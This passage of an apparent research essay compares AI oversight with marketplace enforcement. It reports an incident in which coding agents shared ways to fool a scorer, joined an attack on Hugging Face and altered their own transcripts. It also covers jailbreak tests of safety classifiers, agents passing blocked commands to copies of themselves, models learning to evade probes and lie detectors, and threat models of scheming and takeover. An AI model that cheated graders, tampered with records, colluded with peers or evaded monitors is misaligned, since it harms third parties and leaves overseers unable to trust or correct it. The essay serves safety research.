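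### What the agents shared

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They shared methods, tools and guesses about the scorer, and divided up the work. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to that agent.

An agent working alone can submit its task only once, and a failed experiment on the scorer may ruin its chance of passing. On the board, some agents volunteered to run experiments that risked their own tasks, and the others learned from the results without taking that risk. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to take part. One recruiter argued that the agent it was messaging was already poisoned and so had no score to lose.

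Lowd and Meek's models assume a single adversary who bears the consequences of every query, so they do not cover groups, which can assign risky queries to the members with the least to lose and share the answers with everyone. It is less clear how much the agents gained from working as a group. METR judged that they reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability was likely to have reached, but the agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. Some of the coordination may have distracted them.

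The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. Agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. That seems to have been a stronger motive than stealing solutions, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solutions. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began soon joined it. In total, about 700 agents took part. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help with the cheating research, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

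### Altered records and unaltered reasoning

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Under looser definitions that also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scoring, the share was around 50%. The agents developed a way to make the record show a different command from the one that had run. METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations it found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no agent erase earlier evidence of cheating.

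The 7% is a minimum, because METR searched the transcripts with AI models, which missed some alterations that the investigators knew about, including those made by the agent that had started the board. More skilful tampering would have been harder to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the searching, and METR noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive.

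Yet the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, where they openly discussed faking evidence, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it all. METR was not sure why. It suggests that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on reasoning may have left the model unconcerned about graders reading it, or that the agents inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would look only at actions.

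The first explanation fits the penalty experiments well. OpenAI and Google each found that a model penalised for its reasoning wrote less about its cheating. In this incident, a model whose reasoning had probably not been penalised wrote freely about its cheating while tampering with the record of its actions. But nobody has compared this model with a version trained under a penalty, and METR could not run it because OpenAI had cut off access after the incident. One agent's reasoning included the question "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?", which gives some support to the second explanation. If the agents wrote freely because they thought their reasoning might not be logged, agents that knew a monitor would read it might behave differently.

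The agents' stated motive for tampering was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely deceived people, and gives as a typical example of the worst cases an agent that submitted malicious code with a misleading description. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives but would offer little protection to a company that relies on automated review, because a record altered to fool a scorer can also mislead a person who reads it.

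The immediate cause was the model's reasoning during the task. The agents wrote down what they expected the scorer to check and chose their actions accordingly. Selection in training may have made the behaviour more likely, since OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI also limited it to events up to 13 July.

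OpenAI had turned off its classifiers for cyberattacks to measure the agents' hacking ability, so the incident also did not test how well monitors catch such behaviour. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but it was not asked to test this.

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use, and some of them have responded to real restrictions. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* lists cases in which an agent passed a blocked command to another copy of itself, or tried to manipulate the user into running a dangerous one. Here too, the model adapted within a task after something had stopped it. OpenAI knows about these attempts because its monitor caught them. The company acknowledges that it "can't confidently quantify false-negative rates" on real traffic without dedicated testing.

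### People who test safeguard classifiers

People have been trying to get around AI safeguards for longer than models have, and developers sometimes pay them to do it. These tests are adaptive, unlike the JailbreaksOverTime study, because people see when the classifier blocks them and can try again.

Anthropic has run several experiments on its "constitutional classifiers", which screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get the chatbot to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. None succeeded, but that version of the classifiers blocked too many harmless requests to be practical.

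Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's automated tests, the same classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

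The two human tests can't be compared directly, because both the classifier and the participants had changed. Still, one would expect this result from making a classifier more lenient and letting more people attack it. It also shows why a low average success rate is a poor guide to whether a determined group will succeed. One success in 100,000 attempts barely affects the average, but the person who finds a working method can use it again and tell others.

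Later classifiers have done better. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that about 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts on a new version had found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Users who adapt do not always defeat the classifier, at least within the time testers have. Outside a test, users have no deadline and less reason to report a weakness they find.

### Users who return after a ban

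A user whose account is banned can open another. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that companies were using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude and train their own models on them, against its rules. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 of these accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the forbidden requests with ordinary customers' traffic, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

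People plainly drove this adaptation. The companies had a commercial reason to continue, and spreading requests over many accounts made each account less conspicuous and its loss less disruptive. Anthropic detected this by looking for patterns across accounts, which a monitor that scores one conversation at a time could not have detected. Anthropic's figures cover only the accounts it identified.

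A user who is refused can also go to another company's model. OpenAI's misuse report of the same month describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but some weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. If the user had not returned, OpenAI could have counted the refusal as a success for its safeguards.

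## Where sellers and AI systems are alike and where they differ

Someone who tries another company's chatbot after the first one refuses a request behaves much like a seller who moves to another marketplace, so the evidence about sellers probably applies fairly directly to such people. It is less clear how well that evidence applies when the monitor is watching the AI system itself. The system has nothing to sell and may not be trying to avoid detection, and its developer can read its reasoning and retrain it. Some of these differences should make an AI monitor perform better than a marketplace's classifier, and others worse.

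### What a developer can see

A marketplace can see a seller's listings but usually has to guess at the reasoning behind them. The closest it gets to that reasoning is something like the Facebook group description that told members to use codes to avoid a ban. An AI developer can read a model's written reasoning and can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. This access gives the AI monitor a clear advantage. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, the same monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning.

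How much the reasoning helps depends on the model. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compares gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model, with a version modified to have more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. The modified version's reasoning revealed less on several tests, even when it was not told to hide anything, apparently because it completed side tasks without mentioning them.

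Probes can stop working too. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole and penalised it whenever a probe flagged its answer. The model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already tended to miss. Later its internal activations shifted, so the same text scored lower than it would have in the original model. Sellers can change a photograph, but they can't change how the marketplace's classifier scores a given photograph.

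*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports a probe whose score had fallen to its minimum while the models in every training run were cheating. In both experiments, the monitor's output was part of the training reward. A monitor that isn't used in training should keep much more of its advantage.

### Who gets more practice

AI developers can run a model thousands of times in situations they choose, replay its actions, and keep old versions to test again later. Platforms can rescan a seller's old listings, but they can't find out what else the seller would have written at the time.

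Retesting an old model with improved audits can show how much earlier audits missed. David Johnston of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, compared the misbehaviour scores in successive Anthropic model reports and found that older models' scores tended to rise as the audits improved. These scores measure severity, and the AI judge changed each time, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate. But if a model's measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 2% to 4% over several rounds of audits and then levelled off, the first audit probably caught about half of the misbehaviour.

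Training also gives the model practice. A full programming run in Wong and colleagues' experiments had 400 rounds with 256 scored answers in each, or 102,400 attempts. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer typically needed a number of attempts in that range to find a good disguise, and a model in training loses nothing by making each attempt. A developer who makes the monitor part of the reward therefore gives the model feedback that platforms try to make hard for sellers to get.

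Keeping the monitor out of the reward removes most of this feedback, but not all. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI points out that training still favours models that pass a check to some extent if developers use that check to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. Developers are unlikely to scrap an expensive system over one failed check, so they will probably adjust the training and try again, which creates another chance of producing a model that passes.

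FAR AI also suggests that the developer could periodically reset the main system to an earlier version and continue training it with the improved overseer. The overseer would then only have to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. A marketplace can't use this remedy, because it can't make its sellers forget what they have learned.

A deployed model may also have information about monitors before it encounters one, because researchers publish papers on how monitors work. This gives the model an advantage, although the information may mislead it, as happened with the ExploitGym agents.

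### Whether the system wants to evade

An ivory dealer loses money when detection works, but an AI system may have no such reason to evade it. The system's motives are also hard to infer from good behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that very different motivations could all produce the behaviour that training rewards.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three broad possibilities. An AI system might want to score well or to stay in use. It might be a "schemer", which behaves well to gain influence for some other purpose. Or it might have a collection of narrower habits that together happen to produce a high score.

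These would pose different problems for a monitor. A system with a patchwork of habits would repeat whatever worked in training, and in an unfamiliar setting it might break the rules openly, like the many wildlife sellers who don't disguise their adverts. A system that wanted good scores would have a reason to evade checks that affected its score, but less reason to evade others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such systems as notably safer in many ways than schemers.

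A scheming AI would have the same motive as a dealer, but it could wait because it wouldn't need regular income. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* describes the risk of models that watch for rare opportunities to do something with large effects when they are unlikely to be caught. Such a model could have no record of misbehavior before it found one of these opportunities.

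If most AI systems don't want to evade detection, monitors should do better against them than classifiers do against sellers. But a developer can't count on this, because *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use. It also notes that its theory leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

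### Concealment without customers

Sellers have to stay recognisable to buyers, which limits how obscure their codes can be. A model that cheats on a programming test doesn't need buyers to recognise it, so it can use a different disguise every time, and investigators can't learn the disguise by posing as customers. In this respect, the model is harder to detect than the sellers.

The exception is when several agents work together, because they have to understand each other. Copies of one model might need less explanation than strangers do, but METR's investigators could still read the messages the ExploitGym agents used to share their methods.

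### Many copies of one model

Sellers differ in skill, stock and nerve, whereas a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model. If a monitor catches one copy cheating, the others probably share the habit, and the developer can retrain or restrict them all. A platform that catches one ivory dealer learns only about that dealer and perhaps a few others who use the same template.

Copies of a model can also evade detection together. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of possible disguises. If 1,000 sellers each choose a disguise independently, about 100 will get through, rarely many more or fewer. If 1,000 copies of a model all use the same disguise, there is a 90% chance that the classifier catches all of them and a 10% chance that it catches none. The average number of misses is 100 in both cases.

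Developers should prefer the copies if they can repair the damage from a miss, because catching one leads to a general fix. If a coordinated failure could do permanent harm, the 10% chance of missing every copy is much worse than a small but steady number of misses.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Marketplaces get some of their information from brand owners, card companies and others who have nothing in common with the sellers. An AI monitor, however, is often another language model, which may have learned from much the same text as the model it watches, so both may miss the same things.

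Using several monitors helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges are then worth about 3.5 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

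Switching to a different kind of judge may not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model. The paper could not establish why, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers.

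Disagreement between monitors is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if models consistently make the same error, a check will find no contradiction.

Most of this research is about grading answers, so the exact correlations may not apply to monitors that look for sabotage or cheating. Wong and colleagues did test judges on cheating. In three of their training runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who kept those three in reserve would have had some protection, but much less than three independent judges should provide.

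### Selection without intent

Like a platform's removals, training can favour undetected behaviour without anyone intending it, as happened with Google's accidental penalty. But removing a listing differs from penalising a model, and Wong and colleagues' experiments help to separate the effects of the two.

In some runs, the researchers penalised answers that the monitor flagged. In others they dropped those answers from the training data, which is closer to what a marketplace does. When the monitor was a probe, the penalty shifted the model's internal numbers in a way that made cheating harder to detect. Dropping the flagged answers prevented this shift, but some models still learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed from the start. When the monitor was a language model, dropping flagged answers had no advantage over penalising them.

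Selection also requires a pattern in the monitor's mistakes. Wong and colleagues created artificial monitors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy controlled cheating at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. No style of cheating was more likely than another to get past the artificial monitors, so training could not favour one style over another. Reassuring text could mislead the real judge, and such text became more common. Among cheating answers, 5% had an explanatory passage after the code in unmonitored runs, compared with 29% in runs where the judge gave penalties.

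Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, provide an even clearer example. They trained models to answer questions, using a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that their detector caught. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies and misses the rest at random, a lie earns on average

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*.

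Lying should therefore be worthwhile only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. In the experiment, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time once the catch rate fell below about 75%. They could lie this often because training had concentrated their answers on the kinds of lie that the detector missed, so they almost never got caught.

Sellers can learn to evade detection by copying the listings that survive. Developers can limit this kind of learning in AI models in ways that platforms can't with sellers. When Cundy and Gleave trained models on fixed pairs of answers, rather than on answers the models generated during training, fewer than 25% of answers were lies at realistic catch rates. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original, honest model also pushed lying towards zero, even when the detector caught only about 70% of lies. Higher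 catch rates helped too, and one model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied 8% of the time. All these models were small, and a larger one might learn what the detector misses from fewer examples.

Marketplace removals also differ from AI training because they change which sellers and listings remain, while training changes the system itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training to the development of a single organism, and people's choices about which models to use, ban or copy to evolution. Removals are more like evolution, since a seller who doesn't react to them stays the same. Training alters the system that will produce all later behaviour, including behaviour on tasks that the monitor never scored. That may be why evasion learned against one judge also worked against others, although the judges may just have had the same weaknesses.

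Because training changes the system, it can also make honesty more rewarding, whereas a marketplace has little power to make an ivory dealer better at selling something legal. Wong and colleagues gave some models easier programming problems, which they could solve properly more often. Without any monitor, 60% of runs on the easy problems ended in cheating, compared with all runs on the hard ones.

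### Are overseers too easy to exploit?

FAR AI's 2023 paper argues that all the machine-learning systems of its time could be exploited, including those that developers would use to oversee more capable ones. Its main evidence came from the board game Go. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, lost 97% of games to an opponent that FAR AI had trained to exploit it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo's high average skill did not protect it from an opponent trained to find its worst mistakes.

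By this argument, the danger is greatest when the overseer's score is the training reward, because training then rewards the system for finding the overseer's mistakes. FAR AI rated the risk as high for such methods and as low to medium for tools that only audit a finished system. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the underlying problem before AI transformed society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. Those numbers are opinions from early 2023, but later experiments support the ranking of risks. They also show that exploitation is not inevitable, since some models trained with lie detectors became honest.

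Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gave alignment researchers a similar warning in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In ten years, researchers had written over 9,000 papers about how tiny changes to a picture could fool image classifiers, and had made very limited progress. Many of the proposed defences had seemed to work only because their designers tested them badly. For one defence from a leading security conference, Carlini changed one character in the attack code, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

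Carlini recommends testing against an adversary even when nobody expects one, because this estimates the worst case. If someone trying to cause a failure can't, the failure is unlikely to happen by chance. The same test is harder for language models, because there is no simple formula for whether an answer helps someone build a bomb, while it is easy to check whether an image classifier has mistaken a cat for guacamole. Carlini accepts that text may be easier to defend than images, but worries that nobody would know whether a defence had worked.

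Research on attacking image classifiers may make AI monitors look easier to evade than they are. The attackers in that research usually had full access to the classifier and could change any pixel. An agent normally doesn't have that access to its monitor, and it still has to complete its forbidden task after disguising it. Anthropic's recent classifiers also held up fairly well against paid testers, although the testers were people rather than AI systems.

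Other alignment researchers have proposed measuring oversight by attacking it deliberately with the model it is supposed to oversee. Suppose a developer fears that a model could hide security flaws in its code. The developer could train a copy to write code that looks good to the overseer but deletes a particular file, which the copy should be unable to reach. It is easy to check whether the file has gone, so the developer knows whether the overseer missed something. The reward for the copy could be

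*R* = *αR*<sub>oversight</sub> − (1 − *α*)*R*<sub>true</sub>,

where *R*<sub>oversight</sub> is the overseer's score, *R*<sub>true</sub> is the quality of the work according to a slower and more reliable check, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. As *α* falls, training pushes the copy towards worse work. If the copy can do serious damage while getting ordinary scores from the overseer, the oversight isn't good enough. If no amount of training produces such a copy, that is good evidence that the oversight is adequate for that model in that setting.

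Unlike FAR AI, supporters of this proposal think an automated overseer can have weaknesses as long as people keep correcting it during training, so they would test the whole procedure, including the people. AI developers have a substantial advantage here over platforms, which can hire testers to pose as sellers but can't train a real seller to find the classifier's weaknesses.

The proposal has two main weaknesses. First, a model that deliberately performed badly in the test would make the oversight look better than it was. The proposal's supporters expect developers can usually prevent this, except in cases such as a secret signal that training would never happen to elicit. Second, the developer has to think of the right kinds of failure to test.

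### A race between evasion and supervision

Johnston's model for EleutherAI treats oversight as a race in which AI works on both sides. It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two pools. The cooperative pool helps to improve monitoring, and the uncooperative pool produces ways to evade it. If *m* is the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and fixes, and *e* is the stock of ways to escape them, the share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers is

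*m* / (*m* + *e*).

Evasion methods accumulate partly because uncooperative AI systems develop them and partly because larger and more automated systems are harder to check. If supervision falls behind, more uncooperative systems enter the next generation and weaken supervision further. A marketplace has no such feedback loop, because suspended sellers don't help build its next classifier.

With Johnston's central estimates, uncooperative work rises from 5% of AI labour to about 25%. Tripling the effort on monitoring would keep it under 10%, the level above which Johnston considers the risk high. Fixing known problems faster would also help, but would take about a sixfold increase, because developers can only fix what they have found.

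These figures depend heavily on guesses. The model assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour produces evasion twice as effectively as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring, and Johnston has no strong reason for choosing two. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it spreads, the uncooperative share settles at around 1.5%.

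The model is more useful for judging what a low rate of detected misbehaviour means. The uncooperative share ended below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures. This good outcome occurred in 60% of the futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour, compared with 29% of those where it was higher. The trend is therefore informative, but for every good future there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good one's.

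### Raising costs when one miss is too many

Enforcement against sellers can succeed without catching everyone if it makes the trade unprofitable. The same approach can work when training AI models. In Wong and colleagues' programming tasks, a model earned 0.5 points for code that ran and another 3 for passing the tests, and it lost 3 if the monitor flagged its answer. With an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and earned an average of about 1.25 points after allowing for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, cheating would earn more than honest work if the monitor's accuracy fell below about 83%.

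This is enough when the harm from each miss is limited. FAR AI would accept an AI system that adversaries could trick into giving them 10% more in a trade, for example, but not one that they could exploit to cause a catastrophe. Stopping 95% of illegal handbag sales is a good result for a platform, but an AI monitor that stops 95% of attempts to steal a model's weights (the numbers that define it) may have failed completely. Sellers also need repeated sales, which give the platform many chances to catch them, whereas an AI system might need to act only once. On Twitter, the accounts that posted least were the most likely to survive.

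What happens after a catch then matters as much as the miss rate. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of serious attempts. If the developer withdraws the system for good after the first catch, the chance that any attempt succeeds is 1%. If the developer instead redeploys the system after a repair that leaves its tendency to make such attempts in place, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Johnston assumes that a failed evasion will usually be close to fatal for an uncooperative system, and so expects such systems to put more effort into evasion. FAR AI expects developers to adjust a system and try again, which is closer to the second case. Counterfeit shops could also try again, and were often trading within a week or two of losing a domain.

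A penalty also works only if its target responds to it. A seller who hears that another seller lost an account may stop. A model that acts from habit won't respond to a punishment that never appeared in its training, and a scheming model might accept a high risk of discovery for one large gain.

Developers can rely less on deterrence by checking the most dangerous actions before they take effect. Johnston notes that an uncooperative system may need very few harmful actions to succeed, but that monitors can concentrate on the actions that matter most. A marketplace could never afford to have people inspect most of its listings. But if an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and only five of them could change its own permissions, a person can review all five, as long as the developer knows in advance which five they are.
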